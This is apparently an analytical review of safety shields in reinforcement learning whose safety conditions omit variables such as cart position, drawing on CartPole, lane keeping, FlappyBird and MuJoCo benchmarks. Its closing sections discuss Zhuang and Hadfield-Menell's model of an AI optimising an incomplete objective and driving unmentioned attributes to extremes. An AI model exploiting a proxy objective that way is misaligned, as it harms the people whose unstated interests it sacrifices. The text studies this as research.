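*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) uses a cart-pole shield whose safety condition deliberately covers only the pole, which must stay within 0.2095 radians (12°). The reward handles the cart's position instead, with a penalty of 1 and a reset whenever the cart moves more than 2.4 m from its start.

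The paper scores each combination of shield and learner over 1,000 episodes, and lower scores are better. When learning used the original state variables, the unshielded controller scored 0.007, and controllers with two versions of the angle-only shield scored 0.019 and 0.001. When learning used transformed variables, all three scored 0.000. If these are averages per episode, even the worst controller left the track only about 19 times in 1,000 episodes.

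A controller can therefore perform well with a shield that omits position when the reward includes position. The comparison is limited because the learning method was different and the unshielded controllers also did well. It still makes the omission less convincing as a full explanation for the pre-computation shield's failure, since the learner in that experiment also lost future reward whenever the cart left the track.

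The same paper shows why designers find the omission attractive. The angle-only shield needed a 30-by-30 grid of 900 cells over two variables and took about half a second to compute. At the same resolution, a grid over all four variables would need 810,000 cells. Politowicz and colleagues object to pre-computation partly because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the angle-only version for CartPole requires little.

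#### Two explanations for the model-based shield

The omission is a more plausible cause of the model-based shield's poor result. This shield rejects an action if every simulated future leads to an unsafe state, but running off the track with the pole upright counts as safe under an angle-only definition.

But the paper gives another explanation when it discusses its video-game task, where it attributes the shield's weakness to a model that did not accurately signal danger. It adds that the same reason applied in CartPole. The two explanations identify different faults, which need different repairs.

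Adding position to the specification might not have been enough. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* looked five steps ahead in its main tests, which in CartPole would be 0.1 seconds. A cart moving at 1.6 m/s, as in the drift calculated above, needs much longer to stop, because it must first lean the pole backwards to brake without dropping it. Even with a constant backward lean of 12°, the cart would slow at only about 2.1 m/s² and would need about 0.6 m and 38 steps to stop. With two possible actions at each step, trying every 38-step sequence would take about 275 billion simulations. The Atari paper says that the computation its method needs grows exponentially with the look-ahead.

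Testing four versions of the pre-computation shield would separate the proposed causes. The specification would either include or omit the cart's position, and training would assign credit to either the proposed action or the executed one. If adding position helped under both ways of assigning credit, its omission would be a real cause. The model-based shield would need a similar comparison between short and long look-ahead. In every run, the researchers should record whether the angle limit or the position limit ended the episode, because a low score could mean a fallen pole, a cart off the track or both.

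### How the experiment counted unsafe actions

Politowicz and colleagues report that their shield kept the agent safe in its test run, while the unshielded agent took unsafe actions that ended the episode early. They identified unsafe actions with the same rule that the shield enforced, so a push that sent the cart over the edge with its pole upright would have counted as safe.

The shield also replaces every action on its list, so a count of zero shows only that the program applied the rule. Bastani's cart-pole test has the same limitation because its safety score is the probability that a random state from a run is within the angle limit. At the target velocity of 0.1, a cart starting at the centre would reach a position limit of 2.4 in 24 seconds and still get a perfect safety score.

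Episode reward is a better guide than the safety count in Politowicz and colleagues' experiment, because the simulator ends an episode when either the pole or the cart exceeds its limits. An agent that earns the full 200 points has kept both within them. The strong reward result for the permissibility shield is therefore evidence that its agent learned to control the cart's position, which the safety count does not measure.

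### Can a specification be incomplete?

Politowicz and colleagues conclude that users do not need to list the unsafe actions for every state. They argue that the agent can learn from the listed examples and from task failures, then generalise to situations the list omits.

The paper's CartPole result supports the claim for the final policy. The safety rule omitted the cart's position, but when the cart left the track, the episode ended and the agent lost all later rewards. It could learn from this to stay near the centre.

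The paper also claims that the shield guarantees correctness. That is true of a shield that blocks every action in $A_{unp}(s)$, which by definition contains every unsafe action. But the shield in the experiment checked a short list written by hand, so it could not block a push that the list omitted, even if the neural network later learned to avoid it. The paper says users can leave the set incomplete, but the guarantee no longer holds if they do.

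The method's assumption that a push in the wrong direction is suboptimal does not fit CartPole either. Such a push at 3° does not end the episode. From rest, the pole would need about eight wrong pushes in a row to reach 12°. By the simulator's equations, one wrong push followed by two corrective ones takes the pole to only about 3.4°. The agent could still earn the maximum reward, so the wrong push is not necessarily suboptimal.

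A smaller mismatch concerns the rewards. The assumption requires a failing step to earn less than every other step, and the paper's reward formula gives it 0 instead of 1. But in the standard task, Gymnasium gives a reward of 1 for every step, including the one that ends the episode. It also has an option that gives 0 for ordinary steps and −1 for failure, which is closer to the assumption. The difference probably matters little for learning, since in every version an agent that fails either loses its future rewards or receives a penalty.

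A more serious problem is that the agent has to fail before it can learn what the list omits. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their agent did not behave perfectly at the start. They attribute this to its need to interact with the environment and to shields guaranteeing safety for only a single step. That limit applies to a rule that checks only the current action, but not to the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues and of Bastani, which also account for later steps.

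In a simulator, running off the track only forces a restart. On a real machine, the cart would have to hit the edge, perhaps many times, for the agent to learn about it this way.

The angle rule can even push the cart towards the edge. Suppose the cart is near the right-hand end of the track and the pole is leaning 4° to the right and moving outward. The prose version of the rule forbids a push to the left, so the shield pushes the cart right. This helps keep the pole upright but adds about 0.2 m/s to the cart's speed towards the edge. Even if the agent has learned that the edge is dangerous, it cannot override the shield.

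The argument for incomplete specifications also requires the environment to signal the failures that the specification misses. Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum* does not end an episode because of the cart's position. If the reward did not depend on position either, an agent trained there with an angle-only rule would get no signal about where a real track ends.

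## Omitted variables in other control benchmarks

Many control benchmarks use a safety condition that depends on only part of the state, but few have the same fault as CartPole. The omitted variable is often a speed, which usually causes failure only by changing a position later. In that case the condition can be sound, and the shield needs look-ahead more than another variable. In a few tasks, such as driving a cart along a track of unstated length, whether the omission is a fault depends on what counts as failure in the intended use.

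### Lane keeping

Politowicz and colleagues also tested their shield on a lane-keeping task in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The agent controls only the steering. The state includes the car's angle, its speed in three directions and its position $\delta$ relative to the centre of the road, which is −1 at the right edge and 1 at the left edge. The reward is 0 on the road and −200 off it. An episode ends when the car leaves the road or after about 5,000 steps, which is two laps.

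The safety rule uses only $\delta$. It forbids right turns when $\delta$ is below −0.5 and left turns when $\delta$ is above 0.5. If the agent proposes a forbidden turn, the backup policy turns by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Whether this keeps the car on the road depends on its heading and speed. Suppose the road is straight and 10 m wide, and a car travelling at 20 m/s reaches $\delta = -0.5$, which is 2.5 m from the right edge. If the car points 2° towards the edge, it has about 3.6 seconds before it leaves the road. At 10° it has 0.7 seconds. To straighten out in time, it must follow a circle whose radius $R$ satisfies

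$$R(1 - \cos 10^\circ) \le 2.5,$$

so $R$ can be at most about 165 m. That takes a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R \approx 2.4$ m/s², which is easy. At 40 m/s it would take 9.7 m/s², which is near the limit of ordinary tyres. The rule treats all these cars alike.

The rule also permits corrections that are too weak. A car pointing at the edge can drive straight, or turn very slightly left, and leave the road without making a forbidden turn. If the agent proposes a slight right turn, the shield substitutes an equally slight left turn. Politowicz and colleagues note that a shield checking a single step cannot prevent the danger of a vehicle turning too late.

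Even so, heading and speed are not omitted variables in this benchmark. The only failure is leaving the road, so a car at $\delta = -0.9$ has not failed, whatever its heading or speed. A car fails only by crossing a limit on $\delta$, so a monitor on $\delta$ would record every failure, but it would not look ahead to predict one.

On a public road, heading would be an omitted variable, because a car in the right position can be pointing the wrong way. The limits on $\delta$ would also be wrong, because they are measured from the centre of the road, not the centre of a lane. On a two-way road, a car at $\delta = 0$ straddles the centre line.

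#### How the agents drove

The agent with the permissibility shield converged in 40 episodes. The unshielded agent used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. It needed far more episodes, although its best policy also drove safely in the test run. The weak rule therefore did not stop the shielded agent from learning the task, probably because the agent learned from the −200 penalty what the rule left out.

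The pre-computation shield could not handle continuous steering, so Politowicz and colleagues gave its agent five fixed actions. The agent learned a competitive policy, but it often let momentum carry the car very close to the right edge. They think the agent relied on the shield for control and never learned the consequences of its own actions.

The reward makes this explanation plausible. Every position on the road earns 0, so only the −200 penalty discourages the agent from driving near the edge. If a shield always keeps the car on the road, the agent never receives that penalty. But a car close to the edge is still on the road, so this result is not a failure by the benchmark's definition.

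The model-based shield did much worse than the permissibility shield. Its simulated rollouts still reached safe states when the car was dangerously close to the edge, so it accepted actions that Politowicz and colleagues consider unsafe. The shield rejects an action only if every simulated future is unsafe, so while the car can still be saved, one rollout with hard left steering is enough for it to approve almost any action. Approving an action near the edge is therefore not an error in itself.

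It becomes an error if the rollouts are too short or the model is wrong. A car 0.5 m from the edge, travelling at 20 m/s and pointing 10° towards it, takes about 0.14 seconds to leave the road. Rollouts shorter than that all end on the road, even when no steering could save the car. Politowicz and colleagues blame inaccurate danger signals from the model. Short rollouts could also explain their results, but neither explanation involves a variable missing from the safety condition.

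### FlappyBird

In the video game FlappyBird, a bird must fly through gaps between upper and lower pipes. At each step, the agent either flaps, which lifts the bird, or lets it fall. The reward is 1 for clearing a pair of pipes, −1 for hitting a pipe, and 0.1 for any other step. An episode ends when the bird hits a pipe or the total reward reaches 1,000.

Politowicz and colleagues wrote a rule that requires the bird to flap when it is below the gap and forbids flapping when it is above. The rule omits the horizontal distance to the pipes and the bird's vertical speed, and these omissions have opposite effects.

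Distance is an omitted variable by the definition used so far, because changing it alone can cause failure. A bird below the gap is safe while the pipes are far away and fails when it reaches them. The condition "the bird is level with the gap" is still sound, at least if the bird is treated as a point, because a bird level with the gap cannot touch a pipe at any distance. But the condition is stricter than necessary, since it makes the bird head for the next gap at once even when it has plenty of time.

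Omitting vertical speed is more dangerous. Suppose the bird is between the pipes, 5 units above the lower one, and falling at 10 units per step. It is still level with the gap, so the rule lets it keep falling, and it hits the pipe on the next step. The rule again lacks look-ahead, and here it leaves no margin, whereas the CartPole rule took effect at 3° of tilt, well before the 12° limit.

The agent's input is the current image and the previous three, from which a neural network can estimate how fast the bird is falling. The rule uses only the bird's height and the heights of the top and bottom of the gap at a single moment, so it cannot account for that speed.

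The agent with the permissibility shield reached an average reward of 200 in 1,550 episodes, while the unshielded agent took 1,750. Politowicz and colleagues note that this modest difference saved more than 20 hours of training. The agent with the model-based shield learned fastest early on but finished below the other two.

Politowicz and colleagues report that the pre-computation shield prevented every unsafe action, yet its agent failed to solve the game. An episode ends early only if the bird hits a pipe, so a low score means the bird kept hitting pipes even though every action passed the shield's check. They attribute the agent's poor learning to its reliance on the shield and to the way it received credit for rewards.

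Whatever the cause, a count of unsafe actions was a poor measure of safety in this game. A monitor that checked the bird's position would have done better, because a bird that hits a pipe is outside the gap at that moment and so violates the safety condition. The rule about actions takes effect too late to prevent the collision.

### A cart-pole that drives to the right

In Bastani's cart-pole test, the cart drives right at a target velocity of 0.1, and the safety condition limits only the pole's angle. The test compares the learned policy alone, the learned policy with the full shield, and the learned policy with a shield that lacks the recovery policy, which is the part of the backup policy that brings a moving cart and pole back towards rest.

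Bastani trained the policies on 200-step runs and tested each controller on 100 random runs of the same length. All three controllers had perfect safety scores. The cart travelled farther with the unshielded learned policy than with the full shield, and it barely moved with the reduced shield. In 1,000-step test runs, both shielded controllers kept their perfect scores, but the unshielded policy's score dropped to almost zero.

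This last figure does not fit the paper's definition of the safety score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen state from a run is safe. The first 200 steps of a long run use the same policy and the same range of starting states as a short run, and the short runs were safe throughout. So at least 200 of the 1,000 states should be safe, for a score of at least 20%. The plot probably shows the share of runs that stay safe throughout. Under either definition, the shield kept the pole up in longer runs and the learned policy alone did not.

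#### Where the cart would end up

The earlier figure of 24 seconds for the cart to travel 2.4 m from the centre assumes that the target velocity is in metres per second. Bastani doesn't give the velocity's unit or the length of a time step. At the 0.02 seconds per step used in OpenAI Gym, 24 seconds is 1,200 steps. The longest test was 1,000 steps, which would have taken the cart to 2.0 m, so a track that stopped at 2.4 m would have caused no failures. If the velocity is instead in metres per step, the cart would pass 2.4 m after 24 steps.

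The paper doesn't mention an end to the track, so the angle condition covers everything that can go wrong in the experiment. Position becomes an omitted variable only if someone uses the controller on a track that ends.

A designer who accounts for a finite track would have to change more than the safety condition. The backup policy steadies the pole wherever the cart is. Bastani notes that one can calculate the region of states where this is safe for a single cart position and then shift it along the track, because the dynamics are the same everywhere. Near the end of a finite track, some of these shifted regions would extend past the edge. The designer would have to shrink them, or the shield would classify states beyond the track as safe for recovery.

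### A shield whose appendix adds the position limit

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, reports a safety probability of 1.000 on a similar cart-pole task. The safety condition in the appendix requires the pole to stay within 0.2095 radians (12°) and the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre, so it covers both ways of failing in the standard task. The main text describes the constraint as preventing the pole from falling, which could be read as another angle-only condition.

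The method extends Bastani's shield to systems with unknown dynamics. It learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Before accepting an action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the backup policy then took over, typically for 20 steps. It computes a region around each predicted state that is meant to contain the true state with high probability. It accepts the action only if every region lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside an invariant set, where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely. Because the safe set includes the position limit, the shield can reject a push that leaves the cart too little room to stop.

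Goodall ran each method five times. The table gives the results for the version of the task that rewards moving at a velocity of 0.1, over runs of up to 200 steps.

| Method | Average return | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shield | 30.7 | 1.000 |
| Bastani's shield | 43.2 | 1.000 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 152.0 | 0.980 |
| PPO with a penalty for unsafe states | 171.0 | 0.811 |

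The last two methods limit violations only on average. They earned much more reward but sometimes broke the safety condition. Bastani's shield had an easier version of the task, with known dynamics and no random disturbances. If Goodall scored the shield against the safe set in the appendix, its perfect result also suggests that Bastani's method can enforce a position limit when the safety condition includes one.

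The scores measure behavior at the end of training. Early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were reliable, the Gaussian-process shield allowed some violations. The shield's theoretical guarantee on this task is a safety probability of 0.98, lower than the measured 1.000.

The appendix leaves two details unclear. First, it defines the velocity reward with a symbol that it uses elsewhere for the cart's position. An agent rewarded for its position could move slightly right and stop, while one rewarded for its velocity would keep heading for the edge. Second, the appendix gives starting values of up to 0.5 for every variable, which would include pole angles far outside the limit and contradict the theorem's assumption that every run starts in the invariant set. Gymnasium's range of 0.05 is more likely.

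#### Limits on position and limits on speed

Goodall's other tasks include a case where omitting speed is harmless and one where omitting position could matter. In four obstacle tasks, a point moves across a plane towards a goal, and the safety condition restricts its position but not its speed. The shield simulates braking for 20 or 40 steps, which is long enough to stop from top speed, and it reached a safety probability of 1.000 on all four tasks. The lane-keeping rule also omits speed, but has no such simulation to compensate.

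The safety condition in the two road tasks instead requires the agent to keep its speed below 0.01 in each direction and allows any position. The backup policy brakes without regard to where the agent will stop. Position would be an omitted variable on a road with a wall or a cliff, but these simulated roads have neither.

The one-dimensional road also gives the agent little reason to speed. The agent starts at position 0 and receives a reward of 20 for reaching the goal at 3.0, plus about 3 for progress along the way, with no bonus for arriving sooner. PPO with a penalty broke the speed limit in every run and averaged a total reward of 22.9, while the shielded agent obeyed the limit and averaged 23.0.

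### Health checks for simulated walkers

Gymnasium also includes robots whose task is to move forward in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research. Some have a built-in health condition, and by default the episode ends when the robot violates it. These conditions determine when a simulation stops, but a researcher can easily mistake them for a full description of a safe posture.

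| Robot | Condition for continuing | Does it limit the torso's angle? |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, with four legs | All state values are finite and the torso's height is between 0.2 and 1.0 m | No |
| Half Cheetah, with two legs | None | No |
| Hopper, with one leg | State values are within ±100, the torso's height is at least 0.7 and its angle is within ±0.2 radians | Yes |

#### Ant

*Ant*, a page in the Farama Foundation's official Gymnasium documentation, lists the torso's orientation among the agent's observations, but the health condition does not use it. An upside-down ant whose torso is at an accepted height therefore passes the check and earns the usual bonus of 1 per step. This follows from the definition and is not evidence that trained ants walk on their backs.

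An upside-down gait need not be a failure under the benchmark's goal of moving forward. It would be one for a real robot with a camera on its back, and orientation would then be an omitted variable. Safety-Gymnasium, a separate collection of tasks for safe reinforcement learning, ends the episode when its Ant falls headfirst, so the two benchmarks define failure differently for much the same robot.

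The height limits can sometimes substitute for the missing angle. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users who load a different robot to set the limits according to its height, and gives a range of 0.48 to 0.68 for ANYmal B, another four-legged robot. If that robot's torso rests below 0.48 m when it lies on its back, the height condition rejects this posture without checking orientation. Limiting the cart's position doesn't work the same way for the cart-pole, because the pole can be upright at any cart position, whereas a robot's posture restricts how high its torso can be.

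Users can also turn off termination, so that the health condition affects only the reward. Before version 5, the Ant received its health bonus at every step, healthy or not, so with termination off the condition had no effect on training. The Farama Foundation lists the unconditional bonus as a bug that version 5 fixed.

#### Half Cheetah

According to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, this robot's episodes never terminate early. The reward at each step is

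$$\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance moved forward, $\Delta t$ is the time between actions and $a$ is the list of torques applied to the joints. The robot's angle appears in the observations but not in this formula. A cheetah sliding on its back earns exactly as much as one running upright at the same speed with torques of the same size.

Half Cheetah has no safety condition at all, rather than an incomplete one. A researcher who counts the cheetah lying on its back as a failure must add a condition on its angle, because neither the termination rule nor the reward accounts for that position.

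#### Hopper

Goodall used Hopper's health limits as the safety condition for the Gaussian-process shield. The limits cover both height and angle, so a hopper that leans too far violates them even if its torso is high enough. The shield achieved a safety probability of 1.000 and a return of 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

That return equals the reward for staying healthy, with no reward for moving forward. At every step, the shield replaced the learned policy's action with the backup policy's, which held the robot upright. Constrained policy optimization averaged a return of 1,005, with a safety probability of 0.976.

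The cause was the invariant set rather than the safety condition. The set was tiny compared with the range of motion that hopping requires, and from almost every state the robot reached, the shield could not confirm that the backup policy would return the robot to this set. Goodall estimated the set by enlarging it in stages and testing each size with 256 simulated runs, stopping when a larger set failed. Such tests can miss rare failures, so the theorem's assumption that the set is invariant has weaker support here than in the cart-pole task.

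## When an omitted variable leads to failure

Most of the omissions in these benchmarks did no harm. In CartPole, the agent with the permissibility shield learned to stay on the track although its safety rule left out the cart's position, and Bastani's cart had no edge to reach. An omitted variable leads to a failure that the safety predicate misses only if four premises all hold:

1. The variable can cause failure by itself, in a state that the predicate accepts.
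2. The predicate does not depend on the variable.
3. Limits on the other variables do not confine it through the dynamics.
4. Neither the reward, the termination rule nor the agent's usual policy keeps it in range.

Premises 1 and 2 establish that there is a failure the predicate does not cover, such as an upright pole on a cart that has run off its track. Premise 3 adds that the system can reach that failure without violating the predicate, and premise 4 that it does. Premise 4 implies premise 3, because a policy that drives the cart off the track with its pole upright proves that the angle limit did not confine the cart. Premise 3 is still worth checking separately, because if the other limits do confine the omitted variable, they do so for every policy, including ones the agent has yet to learn.

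| Case | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| Bastani's cart on a track with no end | 1: position cannot cause failure |
| Goodall's cart-pole, with a position limit in the safe set | 2: the predicate includes position |
| A cart that a clamp holds in the middle of the track | 3: the cart cannot move |
| The permissibility shield in CartPole | 4: leaving the track costs the agent its later rewards |
| Bastani's controller on a track that ends | None, if the run is long enough |

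Premise 1 excludes some variables that look dangerous, such as the distance to the pipes in FlappyBird, where the condition "level with the gap" already rejects every collision. To test this premise, an engineer can hold the variables in the condition at values it accepts, vary the omitted one and see whether the system fails. An engineer can check premise 2 just by reading the formula, but the other two premises depend on how the system moves and what the agent learns.

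### How long a tighter limit can hold the cart

An angle-only predicate is unsound however tight its angle limit, but a tight limit can still keep the cart from reaching the edge before the episode ends.

Eliminating the push from the simulator's two equations gives the cart's acceleration in terms of the pole alone:

$$\ddot{x} = g\tan\theta - \frac{4\ell}{3}\,\frac{\dot\omega}{\cos\theta}.$$

The first term is the familiar acceleration at a steady tilt. The second is the kick the cart gets when the pole swings. For small angles and a pole that starts at rest, these kicks move the cart by about $4\ell/3$ times the change in angle. With a half-length of 0.5 m, a swing of 2° shifts the cart by only about 2 cm. Over several seconds the tilt matters far more, so a cart that starts at rest in the centre and keeps its pole within $\theta_{\max}$ can travel at most about

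$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,T^2\tan\theta_{\max}$$

in $T$ seconds. The table shows how soon it could reach the edge at 2.4 m.

| Angle limit | Earliest time at the edge | Steps of 0.02 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 12° | 1.5 s | 76 |
| 3° | 3.1 s | 153 |
| 1.75° | 4.0 s | 200 |
| 1° | 5.3 s | 265 |
| 0.28° | 10.0 s | 500 |

Limiting the pole's angle to about 1.75° keeps a centred cart on the track for a 200-step episode, whatever the policy does. For a 500-step episode, the limit must be about 0.28°. The permitted angle is inversely proportional to the square of the episode length, so no limit above zero keeps the cart on the track indefinitely.

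These figures come from the equations, not from an experiment, and they assume the cart starts centred and at rest. Gymnasium can start the cart 0.05 m off centre and moving outward at 0.05 m/s, which lowers the two limits to about 1.57° and 0.22°.

The tighter limit is also nearly useless in practice. If the pole starts vertical and at rest, the first 10 N push in either direction sets it turning at about 0.29 radians per second. It then turns about 0.34° in the next step, passing the 0.28° limit before the agent can correct it. Gymnasium also starts the pole at up to 2.9° from vertical, so about nine in ten episodes would begin past the limit.

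Some dynamics keep an omitted variable within bounds permanently. Suppose a motor starts at room temperature and loses 1 watt of heat for every degree above it. Limiting the heat generated inside the motor to 50 watts keeps the motor within 50 degrees of room temperature, even though the limit does not include temperature. Heat leaves the motor, whereas nothing on a frictionless track removes the cart's speed, so the speed gained from small tilts in one direction adds up. Friction would cap that speed, but the cart would still reach the edge eventually.

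### The failing actions that matter to a policy

If the dynamics don't determine the omitted variable, the outcome depends on the policy. A constraint can be badly wrong about actions the policy would never take without causing a failure. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) worked out exactly which errors matter.

They call a state viable if some choice of actions can keep the system out of the failure set for ever, and an action viable if it leads to a viable state. A nominal policy $\pi$ proposes an action. The controller then applies whichever permitted action is closest to the proposal, where $J(s,a) = \lVert a - \pi(s)\rVert^2$ measures the distance. Let $a^*(s)$ be the closest viable action. The critical set is

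$$Q_{\text{crit}} = \{(s,a) : s \text{ viable},\ a \text{ not viable},\ J(s,a) \le J(s,a^*(s))\}.$$

Suppose actions run from 0 to 0.8, the policy proposes 0.5, and only actions up to 0.3 are viable. The closest viable action is 0.3, at a distance of 0.2. Actions above 0.3 and up to 0.7 all lead to failure and are at least as close to the proposal as 0.3 is, so they are critical. An action of 0.8 also leads to failure, but a constraint can wrongly permit it without harm, because 0.3 is closer to the proposal and the controller will choose it instead.

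Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any closed constraint that permits the closest viable actions, the controller behaves as if it had been given the full set of viable actions if and only if the constraint excludes the critical set. If the constraint permits a critical action, that action ties with or beats the best viable one. If the constraint excludes the critical set, any permitted action that the controller ranks above the best viable one must itself be viable, because every action ranked that high is either viable or critical.

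In the cart example, running off the track counts as failure, but the constraint limits only the pole's angle. A policy that keeps the pole up and brakes in time wherever braking can still work always proposes a viable action. The critical set is then empty, so the missing position limit makes no difference. If the policy instead keeps driving right, it proposes failing actions near the edge of the track, and the angle-only constraint allows them.

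The experiments used a toy model of a hovering vehicle with one state variable and one action. With a simple linear policy, the agent entered the failure set four times in 20 episodes, the last time in episode 15. The final learned constraint left out 43% of the viable state-action pairs, yet the resulting actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the action range on average, and by at most 10%. When the policy picked actions at random, every failing action in a viable state became critical, and the learned constraint left out only 9% of the viable pairs.

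This result has two limits. The agent learned its constraint by failing, so it needed the environment to signal every kind of failure. Massiani and colleagues also point out that the critical set changes with the policy, which changes throughout training. An omission that is harmless for the tested policy can therefore become harmful after more training, even if the constraint and the dynamics stay the same.

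### Rewards that oppose, ignore or favour movement

The reward is the best guide to where training will take the policy.

A reward discourages movement in the omitted variable if the agent loses something when the variable leaves its range. CartPole's termination rule does this by cutting off the agent's later rewards. This only works if the loss is larger than what the agent gains by leaving the range. If the agent loses 10 points for crossing the edge but earns 15 more points on the way there than it would by staying put, the best policy is still to cross.

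If the reward ignores the variable, how the variable changes depends on the dynamics, the starting state and chance. Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum* would be an example if someone moved its agent to a real track. An unbiased policy is not safe either. Suppose that each second the pole tips at random to 0.5° left or right and holds that angle for the second. The cart then accelerates left or right at about 0.086 m/s². The standard deviation of its position grows as $T^{1.5}$, to about 0.4 m after 4 seconds (200 steps) and 1.6 m after 10 seconds (500 steps). In a 200-step episode the cart cannot reach the edge, even if every tip goes the same way. After 500 steps it is past the edge in about one run in eight. The random tilts are invented, but they show how a short test can miss a fault that is common in longer runs.

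A reward for driving the cart in one direction, such as to the right, removes most of the uncertainty about when failure will occur. The shield keeps the pole up while the cart travels, and the time to failure is roughly the distance to the edge divided by the cart's speed.

### Objectives that use up what they leave out

A reward that omits a variable can also favour changes in it, if the agent can earn more by using that variable up. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of this in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising a function of $n$ variables, when its objective depends on only $k$ of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The remark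 appeared on the website Edge, in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014).

Russell qualified his remark with "often", and it is not a theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in which versions of the remark can be proved.

In their model, a state is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$. A machine receives an objective $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it moves the world through feasible states until $\tilde U$ approaches its highest feasible value.

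Theorem 1 covers any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it mentions. If the state converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. If the state instead converged to $s^*$ with some unmentioned attribute $k$ still above its lower bound $b_k$, lowering $k$ slightly would free some resources, because $C$ rises with every attribute. Because $C$ is continuous, the machine could use those resources to raise some mentioned attribute $j$ slightly. The new state would be feasible and would score higher than $s^*$, since the objective rises with $j$ and does not depend on $k$. This contradicts the assumption that the machine had reached the best score.

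#### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

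Suppose every attribute has a lower bound of zero and the system starts at $(1,1,7,7)$, with high diversity and well-being. One possible path raises the first two attributes equally and lowers the other two equally.

| Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
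| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, then falls to about 14.1. In the last row, the objective rises by 0.14 while utility falls by 1.86. For the first half of this path, the designers would see both their metric and the real outcome improve.

#### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the final state becomes arbitrarily bad, whereas Theorem 1 does not show that it is bad at all. The main condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact. Roughly, changing the state far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than $u$. Theorem 2 proves that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete objective of the same kind, every $u$ and every unmentioned attribute, a low enough bound on that attribute guarantees that utility eventually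 ends up no higher than $u$.

The forward direction extends the trade used for Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest objective score among those with utility of at least $u$. If the lower bound allows it, the machine can reduce an unmentioned attribute a little further and score higher than that state. Its final scores then exceed any available at utility $u$ or above, so its final utility must be below $u$.

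The recommendation example does not quite meet these conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it as doing so. Their model requires $C$ to rise with every attribute, but the square of an attribute also rises as the attribute falls below zero. Lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would therefore use up resources instead of freeing them. The machine has no reason to go below zero, so the loss is real but limited, and the final utility stays at 14.1 however low the bounds are.

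### Is the loss guaranteed?

The philosopher Sven Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition.

Omitting an attribute from the objective guarantees a loss of utility only if the attribute's lower bound is low enough, and real bounds may not be low. In Neth's example, two attributes satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and cannot fall below zero. Utility is $x + y$, but the machine maximizes only $x$. It ends at about $(4.25, 0)$, with a utility of 4.25, which is a loss of 1.75 if it started from $(3,3)$ but a gain of 0.25 if it started from $(2,2)$. If the lower bound on $y$ were −10 instead, the machine would reduce $y$ that far to raise $x$ by another 0.07, and utility would end at about −5.7.

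Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If Neth squeezes $x + y$ into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states, compactness fails, but the machine still ends in the same corner, which is still worse than the middle.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible state with the highest utility, some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the machine then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the starting state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum in the starting state, and that reducing it to its minimum would make utility lower than at the start, whatever values the other attributes took. The machine must then end in a state with lower utility than the starting state.

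Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. In the recommendation example, the start at $(1,1,7,7)$ does not satisfy it, because a state with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, more than the initial 16. The machine still ends with a utility of 14.1, because its objective omits both diversity and well-being.

Actual Balance suits safety problems better than recommendations. If the omitted attribute is the cart's distance from the edge, and nothing the cart could achieve would make up for going over, Actual Balance holds for any cart still on the track. However, Theorem 1 assumes that the machine gains by using up that distance, which is doubtful here.

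### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to prevent the loss. The first is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute that its objective doesn't mention. Every gain on a suitable objective is then an equal gain in utility. Starting from $(1,1,7,7)$, this is safe but achieves nothing, because the squares of diversity and well-being, both fixed at 7, use up 98 of the 100 units. Revenue and engagement quality already have the highest combined value that the remaining 2 units allow.

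A designer who wanted to hold the cart's position fixed would first have to notice that position matters. A penalty on all changes to the state would cover position even if the designer never specified it, but it would also discourage driving to the right, which is the task in Bastani's experiment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect impact limits of this general kind to remain hard to implement robustly.

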